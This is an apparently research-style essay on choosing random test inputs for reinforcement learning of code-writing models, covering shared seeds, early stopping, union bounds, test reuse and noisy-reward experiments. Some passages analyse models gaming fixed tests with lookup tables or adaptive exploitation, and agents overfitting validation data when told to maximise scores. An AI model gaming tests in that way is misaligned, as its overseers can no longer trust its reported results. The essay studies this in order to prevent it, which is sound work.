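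If the formula gives a value below 1, which happens when new candidates use almost none of the budget, the lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) say to use 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) likewise shows that one response per prompt gives the lowest variance if extra prompts use none of the budget. GRPO could not use that plan for its rollouts, because it compares each reward with others in the same group. If all programs are equally faulty, σ_b² is zero and m grows without limit. More verdicts would then measure the programs more precisely but would not help choose between them.

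Genetic algorithm researchers derived this formula decades ago. Miller's *Noise, Sampling, and Efficient Genetic Algorithms* (1997) works out how many samples to take of a noisy fitness score when computing time is limited. *Optimal Sampling and Speed-Up for Genetic Algorithms on the Sampled OneMax Problem*, by Yu, Goldberg and Sastry, restates the result and shows that faster, noisier evaluation doesn't always save work. The task was to find a string of 100 ones, and each string was scored on a sample of its bits. This saved nothing when the population was just large enough to cope with the noise, because noisier scores required a larger population. It saved work only when the population was larger than necessary to begin with. Shortening test runs could have the same drawback if the noisier rewards require more rollouts.

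More rollouts help when the checker is noisy, but they take a lot of compute for the gain. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a small mathematics model trained on noisy rewards scored 24.2 with 8 rollouts per prompt and 28.7 with 32. Training with accurate rewards gave a score of 33.5 with 8 rollouts, so quadrupling the rollouts closed only about half the gap. The errors in that experiment did not come from redrawn test inputs, so the effect may differ in size for fresh seeds.

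### Stopping at the first failure

The calculation so far gives every program the same number of verdicts. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), which uses a language model to score answers, allocates more repeated queries to answers whose scores vary more. If a single violation fails a program, a simpler rule is to stop testing at the first list that reveals a fault, because no later list can change the verdict.

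If testing stops at the first failure or after n lists, the expected number of lists tested is (1 − q)/ε, where q is the probability of passing all n. For the 1% fault and a limit of 500, this is 99 lists. That is about as many as a full run of 100 lists, but it catches the fault 99.3% of the time instead of 63%. A program that fails on half of all lists needs only two on average, while a correct program goes through all 500, so most of the extra testing is on correct programs.

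If the software runs lists in batches, a trainer can do much the same in stages, giving more lists only to programs that have passed so far. Suppose a group contains four correct programs and four with the 1% fault. Every program first gets 100 lists, and those that pass get another 400. The total averages about 2,990 lists, compared with 4,000 if every program gets all 500, and the verdicts are identical. Running one list at a time and stopping at each program's first failure would reduce the total to about 2,400.

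The number of tests a passing program needs depends on how likely it was to be faulty before testing. Each passing list multiplies the odds that the program has the 1% fault by 0.99. If half the programs have that fault, 458 passes bring the probability below 1%. If 90% of them have it, 676 passes are needed. Hard tasks, where more programs are faulty, therefore need longer runs than easy ones for the same confidence. For a 0.1% fault and a 50% starting probability, the number rises to about 4,600.

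The rule is safe only when correct programs rarely fail. If a busy machine causes 1% of runs to time out, a correct program fails at least one of five runs 4.9% of the time. Rerunning the program on the failing list before recording a failure removes most of these errors.

*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) applies early stopping to rollouts instead of test inputs. Its method, SARA, updates an estimate of a prompt's success rate as the rollouts come in. If the first few suggest that the whole group will pass or fail, SARA abandons the prompt and spends the remaining budget on a new one. Noisy verdicts could cause SARA to make two mistakes. Like a filter on reward variance, it would keep a group of eight equally faulty functions whose verdicts differ only by chance. It would also probably abandon a group in which one program has a very rare fault, because the group would look uniformly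 correct until a test exposed the fault. Longer test runs make both mistakes less likely.

### Shared seeds as common random numbers

A shared seed can make comparisons within a group less noisy without any extra tests. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. For two programs with rewards R₁ and R₂,

Var(R₁ − R₂) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) − 2·Cov(R₁, R₂)

The covariance between two programs' rewards is zero when their seeds are independent. A shared seed makes it positive if the programs tend to pass and fail on the same draws, which reduces the variance of the difference between their rewards. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds the same condition for economic simulations, and no gain when the outcomes under a shared seed are uncorrelated.

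Sharing a seed helps most when the alternatives are nearly identical. For example, independent seeds rank one of two copies of the faulty function above the other 46% of the time, and a shared seed never does. In an extreme case, *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) replays a moment in a simulated fire with and without one agent's attempt to suppress the fire, and uses the difference in outcome as the agent's credit. Giving the two replays independent random draws made the variance of this credit 934 times larger than with shared draws, and made 46.9% of the credit samples negative, compared with none.

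Sharing test lists between a correct program and a faulty one changes nothing, because the correct program always scores 1 and so its reward has no covariance with anything. Sharing doesn't help with two unrelated faults either. If two programs fail on separate 1% portions of the lists, no list triggers both faults, and the covariance is very slightly negative.

One program is often a partly repaired version of another. Suppose program A fails on 1% of lists and program B fails on half of those. With independent seeds, B scores higher 38% of the time and A scores higher 14% of the time. With a shared seed, A never scores higher, because it fails every list that B fails, but B scores higher only 24% of the time. The average difference in score is 0.24 either way. Sharing the seed turns the wrong rankings, and an equal number of right ones, into ties.

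Ties become a concern when most of a group has the same fault. If a group has one correct program and seven with the 1% fault, a shared batch of 100 lists misses the fault 37% of the time. All eight programs then pass, and the group contributes nothing. With independent seeds, the seven faulty programs are tested on 700 lists in total, and they all pass less than 0.1% of the time.

These ties don't make the average update smaller if the advantages are simply rewards minus the group mean. When a shared batch does reveal the fault, all seven faulty programs fail together, which gives the correct one a larger advantage. Its average advantage is 0.55 with either kind of seed. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the average is 1.57 with a shared seed and 1.13 without. Sakib notes more generally that the division can make the expected update depend on whether the draws are shared.

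Whether sharing makes the update less noisy depends on how similar the programs' effects on the model's weights are. With advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation, the two extremes are easy to calculate for this group:

- If the eight programs push the weights in unrelated directions with equal force, the variances of their separate advantages add up. The total is 0.20 with a shared seed and 1.42 with independent seeds, so sharing cuts the noise to a seventh. The main reason is that a faulty program can no longer be rewarded in the same group where an identical one is penalised.
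- If the seven faulty programs are near copies and push the weights in the same direction, only their combined advantage matters. Independent seeds average out their luck, while a shared seed makes them all pass or all fail. Sharing then makes the noise seven times larger.

Sakib's counterexample works like the second case. A model chooses between two answers, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. Sharing that error across a group of eight lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards by 9% but multiplies the variance of the update by 2.2. The programs that language models write fall between these extremes. In Sakib's measurements on a small tool-using model, sharing reduced the variance of the mean-centred gradient at every checkpoint.

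Independent seeds remain a workable choice. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) compared pairs of slightly different controllers for simulated robots, using independent random draws for each controller. This gives an estimate of the update that is right on average, and averaging over many pairs reduced its noise. On standard walking tasks, the method used simulation as efficiently as the best existing methods.

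Some tests choose later inputs based on what the program has done so far, for example when they send a random series of commands to a database. The trainer cannot generate all these inputs in advance to keep the programs' random draws aligned. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* proposes deriving each random number from the seed and a label for the event that uses it, instead of taking the next number in a stream. The third write to a particular record would then get the same random value for every program, whatever else each program had done.

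Longer runs make the ties rarer. With 500 shared lists instead of 100, the group with seven faulty programs ties only 0.7% of the time. If testing stops at the first failure, the longer run takes about 1,200 lists for the whole group, compared with about 540 for the shorter one. That is little compute when generating a single rollout takes as much as testing 2,000 lists.

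## Learning theory: when a fixed set of random inputs is enough

With a fixed seed, a program gets the same verdict every time it is tested, but a faulty program can pass throughout training. This risk shrinks as the set of test inputs grows, and with enough inputs, almost no program with a failure rate of 1% or more could pass. The number required depends on how many different faulty programs the set must detect, and on whether the model wrote them before or after receiving feedback on earlier ones.

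### How many lists catch every faulty program

If a single program is written before anyone draws the lists and its failure rate ε is at least 1%, it passes all n lists with probability at most 0.99^n, which is slightly less than e^(−0.01n). This bound falls to 1% at about 460 lists.

With M such programs, the chance that at least one of them passes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, or M·e^(−εn). Mathematicians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ, the risk we are willing to accept, and solving for n gives

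n = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million programs, a failure rate of 1% and a risk of 1%, this is (13.8 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 1,840 lists. That is only four times as many as a single program needs, because n grows with the logarithm of M. Lowering the failure rate tenfold requires ten times as many lists.

We can cover everything a model might write by counting programs by length. There are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, so M = 2^1000 and n is about 69,800. Each extra bit adds about 69 lists. But 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of plain text, barely enough for a short sorting function. A function of 1,000 characters would need about 555,000 lists. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) uses the same kind of bound for learning short programs from examples, and the number of examples also grows in proportion to the program's length.

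These last figures are pessimistic because they count every string of gibberish as a program the test must catch. We can instead count programs by how likely the starting model is to write them. At most a million programs can each have a probability of one in a million or more, so 1,840 lists catch all the faulty ones among them. More generally, we can divide the accepted risk among programs in proportion to their probability p, which replaces ln M in the formula with ln(1/p). If a program is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, then n is about 4,900. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) suggests a similar refinement for counting the prompts that AI agents write. This works only if the lists are independent of the starting model, so they should not have been in its training data. The protection is weakest for programs that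 the starting model would almost never write, such as long tables of stored answers.

All of this assumes that one failure fails the run. If the reward is instead the share of lists a program handles correctly, the fixed set needs more lists, because it must be large enough to estimate each program's failure rate and not only to detect a fault. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound for this. Under that bound, estimating the failure rates of a million programs to within one percentage point, again with 99% confidence, takes about 95,600 lists.

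### Programs written in response to verdicts

The figure of 1,840 lists holds only if the million programs are independent of the lists. In training they aren't, because each verdict changes the model's weights and so influences the programs it writes next. The guarantee can then fail badly, as an adversarial example shows.

Suppose a checksum divides all possible lists into 10,000 equally likely classes, and the trainer tests every program on the same 1,840 lists. The learner first submits 10,000 programs, each of which sorts every list correctly except those in one class, with a different class for each program. A program fails the test exactly when its class contains a fixed list, so the learner can identify the roughly 1,680 classes that contain fixed lists. It then submits a program that sorts correctly only in those classes. This program passes the test but is wrong on 83% of all lists.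 The learner has submitted only 10,001 programs, far fewer than a million, but it chose the last one using information about the fixed lists.

The union bound still works if we count every program that the learner *could* have submitted. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a general version of this argument. Fix all the other randomness in training, including the random choices the model makes when it samples answers. The programs in the first group of eight are then determined in advance. Their verdicts can come out in 2^8 = 256 ways, so there are at most 256 possible second groups, at most 256² possible third groups, and so on. After k groups, the number of programs to cover is at most

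M = 8 × (1 + 256 + 256² + … + 256^(k−1))

With fresh or shared seeds, the trainer draws the lists independently of the programs they test, however much the model has learned from earlier verdicts. The union bound therefore needs to cover only the 8k programs the model wrote. The table shows how many lists are enough to catch every program with a failure rate of at least 1%, with 99% confidence across all training on one task.

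| Groups of eight on one task | Lists per run, fresh or shared seeds | Lists in a fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 670 | 670 |
| 3 | 780 | 1,780 |
| 20 | 970 | 11,200 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 111,000 |

For a task that comes up 20 times, the guarantee takes more than eleven times as much testing if the lists are reused. If generating a rollout takes as much compute as testing 2,000 lists, as in the earlier budget example, then testing one correct program on 11,200 lists takes as much compute as generating five or six more programs. The figures for fixed sets are worst cases, and an ordinary learner would use the information in the verdicts much less efficiently than the adversary above.

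The guarantees for *all* programs of a given length still hold under this kind of feedback. As Dwork and colleagues point out, if a sample is large enough for every member of a class, it doesn't matter how the learner chooses among them. The same is true of the count weighted by the starting model's probabilities. With 69,800 fixed lists, there is only a 1% chance of drawing lists that let some 1,000-bit program pass while being wrong on 1% of lists, whatever sequence of verdicts the learner sees.

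If sorting, reversing and removing duplicates all use the same generator for integer lists, a single fixed seed also gives all three tasks the same inputs. Verdicts on each task then reveal something about the lists used for the others. Using a different fixed seed for each task prevents this.

### Revealing less about the fixed inputs

Statisticians face the same problem when they reuse a holdout set, a portion of data set aside for checking results. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst trying to predict random labels from 10,000 random attributes, where 50% accuracy is the best anyone can do. The analyst had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for the holdout. She kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout and 50% on new data. Because she had used the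 holdout to select attributes, it was no longer an independent test of the classifier.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns about the holdout. If a result is about the same on the training and holdout sets, the algorithm returns only the training figure. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout figure with added noise and counts the query against a limited budget. In the simulation this prevented the overfitting, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes did correlate with the labels.

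A second algorithm from the same paper, SparseValidate, suits pass-or-fail tests better. It answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout and stops after a set number of answers of the rarer kind. If almost all the answers are the same, few sequences of answers are possible, so a smaller holdout is enough. For example, a trainer who replaced the fixed lists after the tenth failing verdict could give up to a million verdicts with about 12,800 lists. Without a limit on failures, the worst-case bound for a million verdicts would be about 69 million lists.

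Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on hidden data. The Ladder shows a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a margin. They tested it against an attack: submit random predictions, keep those that score better than chance, and combine them by majority vote. On 4,000 hidden labels, a conventional leaderboard soon gave the combined entry a score far better than its true performance. The error of such a leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder's score stayed within ordinary sampling error. New records become rare as the best score improves, so most submissions reveal little about the hidden labels.

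This protection can weaken when the feedback covers several criteria, because a submission may set a record on one of them without being the best overall. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the test set may then have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions instead of its logarithm. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with random combinations of existing models. When the feedback included results by task, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback covered only new overall records. A test suite that reports each property separately would give similarly rich feedback.

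In practice, reuse often does less harm than these worst cases suggest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites studies in which researchers built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks after years of reuse. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other, but a shift in the kind of images explained most of this. Bertran and colleagues found much the same with AI agents that develop machine learning models. On eight datasets, the agents did as well when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best as when they saw full scores. In the five classification tasks, accuracy on the reused data was within 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out data. But when the agents could read the validation examples and had instructions to maximise the score at all costs, the score on the reused data was more than 10% better than on held-out data at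 38 of 102 checkpoints.

The method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) aims to guarantee that an agent revising its own machine learning system accepts only real improvements. It reveals only whether each change was accepted, and it requires enough evidence to cover every possible history of decisions. It accepted no false improvements, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by existing methods were false. A comparison method that corrected for the number of tests but not for adaptive choice also accepted no false improvements. Choosing changes in response to earlier results therefore did little visible harm in that experiment, and most of the false improvements probably came from making many noisy comparisons and keeping the changes that scored best.

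None of these remedies transfers directly to rewards, because reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every rollout and so cannot withhold most of them. They are better suited to occasional decisions, such as which saved version of a model to keep. The mild overfitting in competitions also does not show how a model behaves after thousands of weight updates based on one fixed set of inputs. Training experiments are needed to find that out.

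### PEGASUS: reusing the same randomness for every policy

The best theoretical case for fixed seeds comes from simulated control. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) wanted to find good policies (rules that choose an action from the current state) in simulators where the same action can have different results. The usual way to evaluate a policy is to run the simulator several times and average the rewards, but that average changes each time the evaluation is repeated.

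PEGASUS removes the random number generator from the simulator and supplies the random numbers as an input, so the current state, the action and the next random number determine the next state exactly. Before the search begins, it draws a number of scenarios, each made up of a starting state and a sequence of random numbers, one for every step of the simulation. It runs each policy on the same scenarios and averages the rewards. Repeated evaluations of a policy therefore give the same score, so standard optimisation methods can search for the policy with the highest score.

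The search may find a policy that suits these scenarios and no others. Ng and Jordan proved that this is unlikely if the class of policies is simple enough. For policies that choose between two actions, they measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. For example, a class with a VC dimension of 3 can produce all eight combinations on some set of three states, but not all sixteen on any set of four. The number of scenarios required grows only polynomially with this dimension and with the accuracy wanted, and it doesn't depend on how many states the simulator has or how complicated its behaviour is. With that many scenarios, the scores of all policies in the class are probably close to their true values at the same time, a property called uniform convergence. If every score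 is within some margin of the truth, the policy with the best score is within twice that margin of the best policy in the class.

Their main experiment used a simulated bicycle that has to be ridden to a goal one kilometre away. The policy controls the torque on the handlebars and the position of the rider's weight, and the simulator adds a random disturbance to that position. The bicycle falls over if it tilts more than 12 degrees. Each policy had 30 adjustable parameters, 15 for each control, and PEGASUS tuned them on just 30 scenarios of up to 500 steps. The reward also included credit for progress towards the goal.

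Ng and Jordan repeated the search ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 rides. Each policy's median distance travelled to the goal was between 0.995 and 1.07 km. A ride can be slightly shorter than a kilometre because the goal has a radius of 10 metres. The longest of all 500 rides was about 1.07 km. Earlier work with the same simulator had produced winding routes of about 7 km, with a best trial of 1.7 km.

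This is good evidence that a small fixed set can be enough, but it doesn't mean that 30 tests would be enough in a test list. Each scenario contains up to 500 random numbers, so the search used up to 15,000. The rewards also measured progress rather than just pass or fail. Most importantly, a rule with 30 weights and smooth outputs can't easily fit the quirks of particular scenarios, whereas a language model can write programs with arbitrary special cases.

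### Two warnings from the same paper

Ng and Jordan also proved that a class of policies can look simple even though no fixed set of scenarios is enough to evaluate all its policies accurately. Their example has infinitely many actions, and each policy always takes its own single action. Every action leads to a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has an expected value of zero.

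The problem comes from how the simulator uses its random number, which lies between 0 and 1. Each action loses when the number falls in that action's own set of intervals, which have a total length of one half. Every such set with rational endpoints belongs to some action. For any finite set of scenarios, there is therefore an action whose losing intervals contain none of the scenarios' random numbers. The policy that takes this action scores +1 on every scenario, although it wins only half the time on fresh random numbers. Adding scenarios doesn't help, because some action will still avoid the larger set.

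Programs can hide complexity in the same way. Suppose a sorting function contains one integer constant, which it combines with a checksum of the list to decide whether to return the right answer. The function might be wrong on half of all lists whatever the constant is. But if the checksum mixes its inputs well, about one constant in 2^100 gives the right answer on all 100 fixed lists. The function has only one adjustable number, but writing down a value that passes all 100 lists takes about 100 bits. The bit count earlier in this section includes those bits, which a count of adjustable parameters would miss.

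The second warning is that the quality of the chosen policy can depend on how the simulator uses its random numbers. In a 5-by-5 grid world where moves went in a random direction 20% of the time, Ng and Jordan scored all 65,536 policies in a class on the same scenarios and picked the best. A surprisingly small number of scenarios was enough to find good policies. They then scrambled each random number with a hash function that differed for every combination of state and action. The scrambled numbers were still uniformly distributed, so the true value of every policy stayed the same, but PEGASUS found somewhat worse policies on average over 10,000 trials.

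A likely reason is that scrambling makes the effects of chance on different policies less related. With the plain simulator, a random number that lowers one policy's score tends to lower the scores of similar policies too, which leaves their ranking unchanged. After scrambling, chance affects each policy more independently, so the search has more chances to pick one that scored well only by luck. This suggests that a fixed set of test inputs is safer if faulty programs tend to fail on the same lists than if each fails on unrelated ones. The union bound ignores such overlaps, which is one reason its figures are often too high.

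### Optimising on one sample or on many

Stochastic programming, the study of optimisation with random quantities, has long used both fixed and fresh samples. *A Retrospective Approximation Approach for Smooth Stochastic Optimization* (2021) contrasts the two approaches. Sample average approximation draws one sample and optimises the average over it as accurately as possible. PEGASUS does this for policies, and using a fixed seed does it for programs. The stochastic gradient method draws a new sample for each update, as fresh seeds do.

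*Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025) cites the standard result that the optimal solutions of the fixed-sample approach converge to the true ones as the sample grows. This result is of little help when the set stays at 100 lists, because more optimisation then only improves the fit to those lists. If the samples are redrawn, further optimisation also uses more data.

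In some optimisation problems, reusing examples quickly does harm. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) studies a learner that takes one step per example. After a single pass through n examples, a suitable step size gives an error on new data proportional to 1/√n, the best achievable rate. A second pass with the same step size can raise the error to a level that doesn't shrink as n grows. This is a worst case for convex functions with sharp corners, and the same paper shows that overfitting is much slower for smooth functions. The result doesn't predict how a language model will behave when it trains on a task for the second time.

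The problem also arises with seeds when people tune algorithms. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) reports that many research communities fix the seeds of randomised algorithms to make results reproducible. Tuning can then find settings that work well with those seeds and poorly with others. The paper recommends tuning across different seeds and notes that seeds are unlimited, although test problems are often scarce. Mania and colleagues describe an extreme case. If an optimisation method always starts with the same random draw, a researcher can try step sizes until one lands almost exactly on that draw's minimum in a single step. The method then appears to solve the problem at once, but it would give a different result with another seed.

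A method can reuse seeds while still optimising for average performance over all seeds. *Bayesian Optimization Allowing for Common Random Numbers* (2019) compares candidates on the same seeds, but seeks the candidate with the best average over infinitely many seeds. Sharing a seed in GRPO follows the same principle.

Retrospective approximation is a compromise between fresh and fixed inputs that makes several updates on one sample before drawing the next. In the earlier table, a set of about 1,780 lists is enough for three groups of eight, after which the trainer could replace it. This saves almost nothing for integer lists, because drawing them takes little compute. It could be worthwhile if each input takes a long time to prepare, for example because a slow reference program has to calculate the correct output.

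### Lookup tables and lucky passes

The argument so far has been about which programs *could* pass. Fresh inputs also change which programs are worth writing. One example is a lookup table, a program that stores answers instead of working them out.

With a fixed seed, a table containing the 100 test lists and their sorted versions always passes, even if it is wrong on almost every other list. With fresh seeds, a table that has a 90% chance of containing each list the generator draws passes all 100 tests with probability 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. If that chance is 99%, the table passes 37% of the time, and at 99.3% it passes about half the time.

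If every list has ten integers from −20 to 20, all equally likely, there are 41^10, or about 13 million billion, possible lists. A lookup table covering 99.3% of them would not fit in any program a model could write, while a correct sorting function takes a few lines. So fresh inputs make the general rule by far the easiest way to earn the reward.

A table for the fixed lists is short, but a model that sees only verdicts would have trouble finding it. Specifying which 100 of these lists are in the set takes about 4,800 bits, and each verdict provides at most one. A task that comes up 20 times produces 160 verdicts, far too few to identify all the lists. A reward for each list passed would reveal the information faster, and a leak of the lists would reveal it immediately. Without either, the more realistic risk is that an ordinary faulty program happens to pass. Training experiments, covered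 later, address how often models exploit fixed tests.

Random inputs don't deter memorisation when the generator can produce only a few inputs. Suppose it draws lists of at most three values, each a whole number from 0 to 4. There are only 156 such lists, and a table of their answers passes with every seed but fails on longer lists. If the function will only ever receive those 156 lists, the table is a correct program and there is no reason to deter it. A fixed set of all 156 is then safe, and random testing is unnecessary. A run of 100 random draws, with all lists equally likely, covers only about 74 different ones, whereas testing all 156 takes about one and a half times as much compute and gives an exact, repeatable result.

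With large input domains, fresh seeds still occasionally reward a bad program. If a model writes 100,000 different tables with 90% coverage, about three of them will pass their first run. But each run draws new inputs, so a table that passed once still has only a 3 in 100,000 chance of passing again. Under a fixed seed, a table that passes once will pass every time the model writes it, and training makes it steadily more common.

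A lucky pass can still do some harm under fresh seeds. If the other seven programs in the table's group fail, GRPO gives the table an advantage of +2.47. Later failures don't necessarily undo the resulting change to the weights, since a group in which all eight programs fail has no effect. Once the model also writes correct programs, the table almost always scores below them and gets a negative advantage.

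## Training experiments with random reward errors

Fresh seeds make some verdicts wrong, but they also test programs on new inputs. Several research groups have measured how much wrong verdicts alone harm training, mostly by training a model with an accurate checker and deliberately reversing some of its verdicts. The tests stay the same, so training has the noise of fresh seeds without the extra coverage.

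### Reversed test results in code generation

The experiment closest to property-based testing comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained language models on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, and used 90 for validation. Each GRPO group had 16 rollouts, and a program's reward was the share of the three tests it passed. An answer without a properly marked block of code received a reward of −0.25.

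The results for one group form a table with 16 rows, one per program, and three columns, one per test. In the version Plesner and colleagues studied most, they reversed the whole table with probability p, turning every pass into a fail and every fail into a pass. They made this random choice again each time a problem came up, so these are resampled errors. Validation used the true test results.

Most of the runs used Qwen3 8B, an open language model that scored 0.487 before training. Each training step covered 48 problems, so over 260 steps every problem came up about 33 times. Each score below is the average of two evaluations at fixed points near the end of training.

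| Share of groups reversed | Training runs | Late validation score | Difference from accurate rewards, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

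Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than a point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two points. The drop was much larger at 40%. At 50%, the four runs ended with widely different scores, and their average was below the untrained model's score.

The intervals are wide compared with the small losses. At 20% noise, the results rule out a very large loss but not one of almost three points. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, each worth 1.1 points, and the choice of problems adds further uncertainty.

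A stricter measure counts a program only if it passes all three tests, which is closer to the all-or-nothing result of a property-based test. At the model's best evaluation, 81.4% of single attempts met this standard after training with accurate rewards, 81.0% with 30% noise and 75.6% with 40%. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts passed, the 40% runs matched the accurate ones at 89.4%. The noise had made the model less reliable on problems it could still sometimes solve. These figures come from only two runs per setting.

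Other models and tasks provide a little more evidence. GLM4 9B, from a different developer, scored 0.895 at the final common evaluation with 10% noise and 0.884 without noise, in three runs each. Qwen3 8B was also trained on 250 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using an algorithm related to GRPO. Its score rose from 0.540 to a best of 0.600 with accurate rewards and 0.603 with 30% noise, in one run each. The Llama 3.1 8B results are less informative because its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 even with accurate rewards.

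### Why reversing a whole group leaves a usable signal

Suppose a group's rewards are r_1, …, r_G and noise turns each r_i into 1 − r_i. The group's mean m becomes 1 − m, so the distance of each reward from the mean changes from r_i − m to m − r_i. The standard deviation stays the same. Each advantage A_i therefore becomes exactly −A_i. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

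E[A_i′] = (1 − p)A_i + p(−A_i) = (1 − 2p)A_i

If the noise rate p is below one half, the average update points in the same direction as it would with accurate rewards. It is 60% as long at 20% noise, 40% as long at 30% and 20% as long at 40%.

The standard deviation around that average changes much less. For a noisy advantage, it is 2√(p(1 − p)) times the size of the accurate advantage, which is 0.80 times at 20% noise, 0.92 at 30% and 0.98 at 40%. Going from 30% to 40% halves the average but hardly changes the standard deviation, so it takes about 4.6 times as many groups to average out the reversals to the same relative accuracy. That may explain why the score falls so sharply between those two rates.

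Repeated visits to the same problem also help when the reversals are drawn anew on each visit. With 33 visits, less than 1% of problems have their results reversed on most visits at 30% noise, and 12% do at 40% noise. If the reversals were fixed at the start instead, 30% or 40% of problems would have reversed results on every visit.

Two details of the training complicate this calculation. Plesner and colleagues never reversed the −0.25 penalty for a missing block of code, so training still pushed the model to produce one at 50% noise. Early answers also often hit the length limit before reaching the code, so some of the improvement at every noise level may come from the model learning to finish its answers.

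The other complication is clipping, which limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. In these runs, moving a token's probability further no longer improved the training objective once it had risen 28% or fallen 20% from its value when the model wrote the answer. Beyond those limits, reversing the sign of an advantage no longer exactly reverses its effect on the objective. The expected objective then contains an extra term that pulls the probability back towards the permitted range, so the 1 − 2p formula is exact only for updates within the limits.

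### Errors shared by a group and independent errors

Plesner and colleagues also tried reversing less than a whole group, always with a probability of 10%. They reversed one test's results for every program in the group, all three results of individual programs, or individual results. The table gives the best validation score for each type of reversal.

| What each random decision reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
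|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accurate rewards) | 0.900 (4 runs) | 0.905 (3 runs) |
| All results in the group | 0.891 (6 runs) | 0.900 (3 runs) |
| One test, for every program in the group | 0.893 (2 runs) | 0.891 (1 run) |
| All tests, for one program | 0.864 (2 runs) | 0.866 (1 run) |
| One test, for one program | 0.854 (2 runs) | 0.875 (1 run) |

For both models, errors shared across the group did less harm than independent ones. The largest gap for Qwen3 8B was about four points (0.893 versus 0.854), while runs with the same setting typically differed by one or two points. With so few runs, the size of the gap is uncertain.

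The expected reward is p + (1 − 2p)r_i in all four cases, so the difference comes from how the errors affect comparisons within a group. As in the earlier example of an unreliable grader, an error shared by a group of correct programs leaves every advantage at zero, while independent errors penalise some of the programs. With 16 correct programs and a 10% chance of reversing each one's results, 81% of groups contain both high and low rewards, so independent errors keep causing spurious updates on problems the model has already mastered.

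The experiment only partly supports the argument for shared seeds, because redrawing inputs never makes a correct program fail if the property is sound. It is a better reason to eliminate chance failures of correct code, such as time-outs, than to share seeds.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

A trainer who knows how often the checker is wrong may be able to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* develops two ways to do this for mathematics problems. Its error model has a false-positive rate a, the probability that a wrong answer gets a 1, and a false-negative rate b, the probability that a correct answer gets a 0. Each rate is the same for every question and answer, and the two add up to less than 1.

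The backward correction works back from the noisy reward R to an estimate of the true one:

corrected reward = (R − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 10% and b = 20%, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, but dividing by 1 − a − b makes it more variable, especially when the checker is poor.

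The forward correction changes the weight of each answer in the update instead of changing the reward. A rejected answer gets the weight b − 1 (−0.8 in the example) and an accepted one gets b (+0.2). The average weight for a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. For a wrong answer it is −(1 − a − b), or −0.7. The update therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct answers become more likely because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. This method requires only b, which is often easier to estimate than a.

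GRPO's usual normalisation cancels both corrections. Each correction multiplies the original rewards by one constant and shifts them by another. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift, and dividing by its standard deviation removes the multiplication, so the model would receive the same advantages as it would without the correction. The experiments therefore used the corrected values in the update without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

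In the main test, the checker's verdicts had 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, drawn separately for each answer. On average over six mathematics benchmarks, both corrections did better than uncorrected training and came close to training with accurate rewards. Uncorrected noise also harmed performance outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.7 to 50.0 after uncorrected training, but was 60.8 with the backward correction and 61.3 with the forward one.

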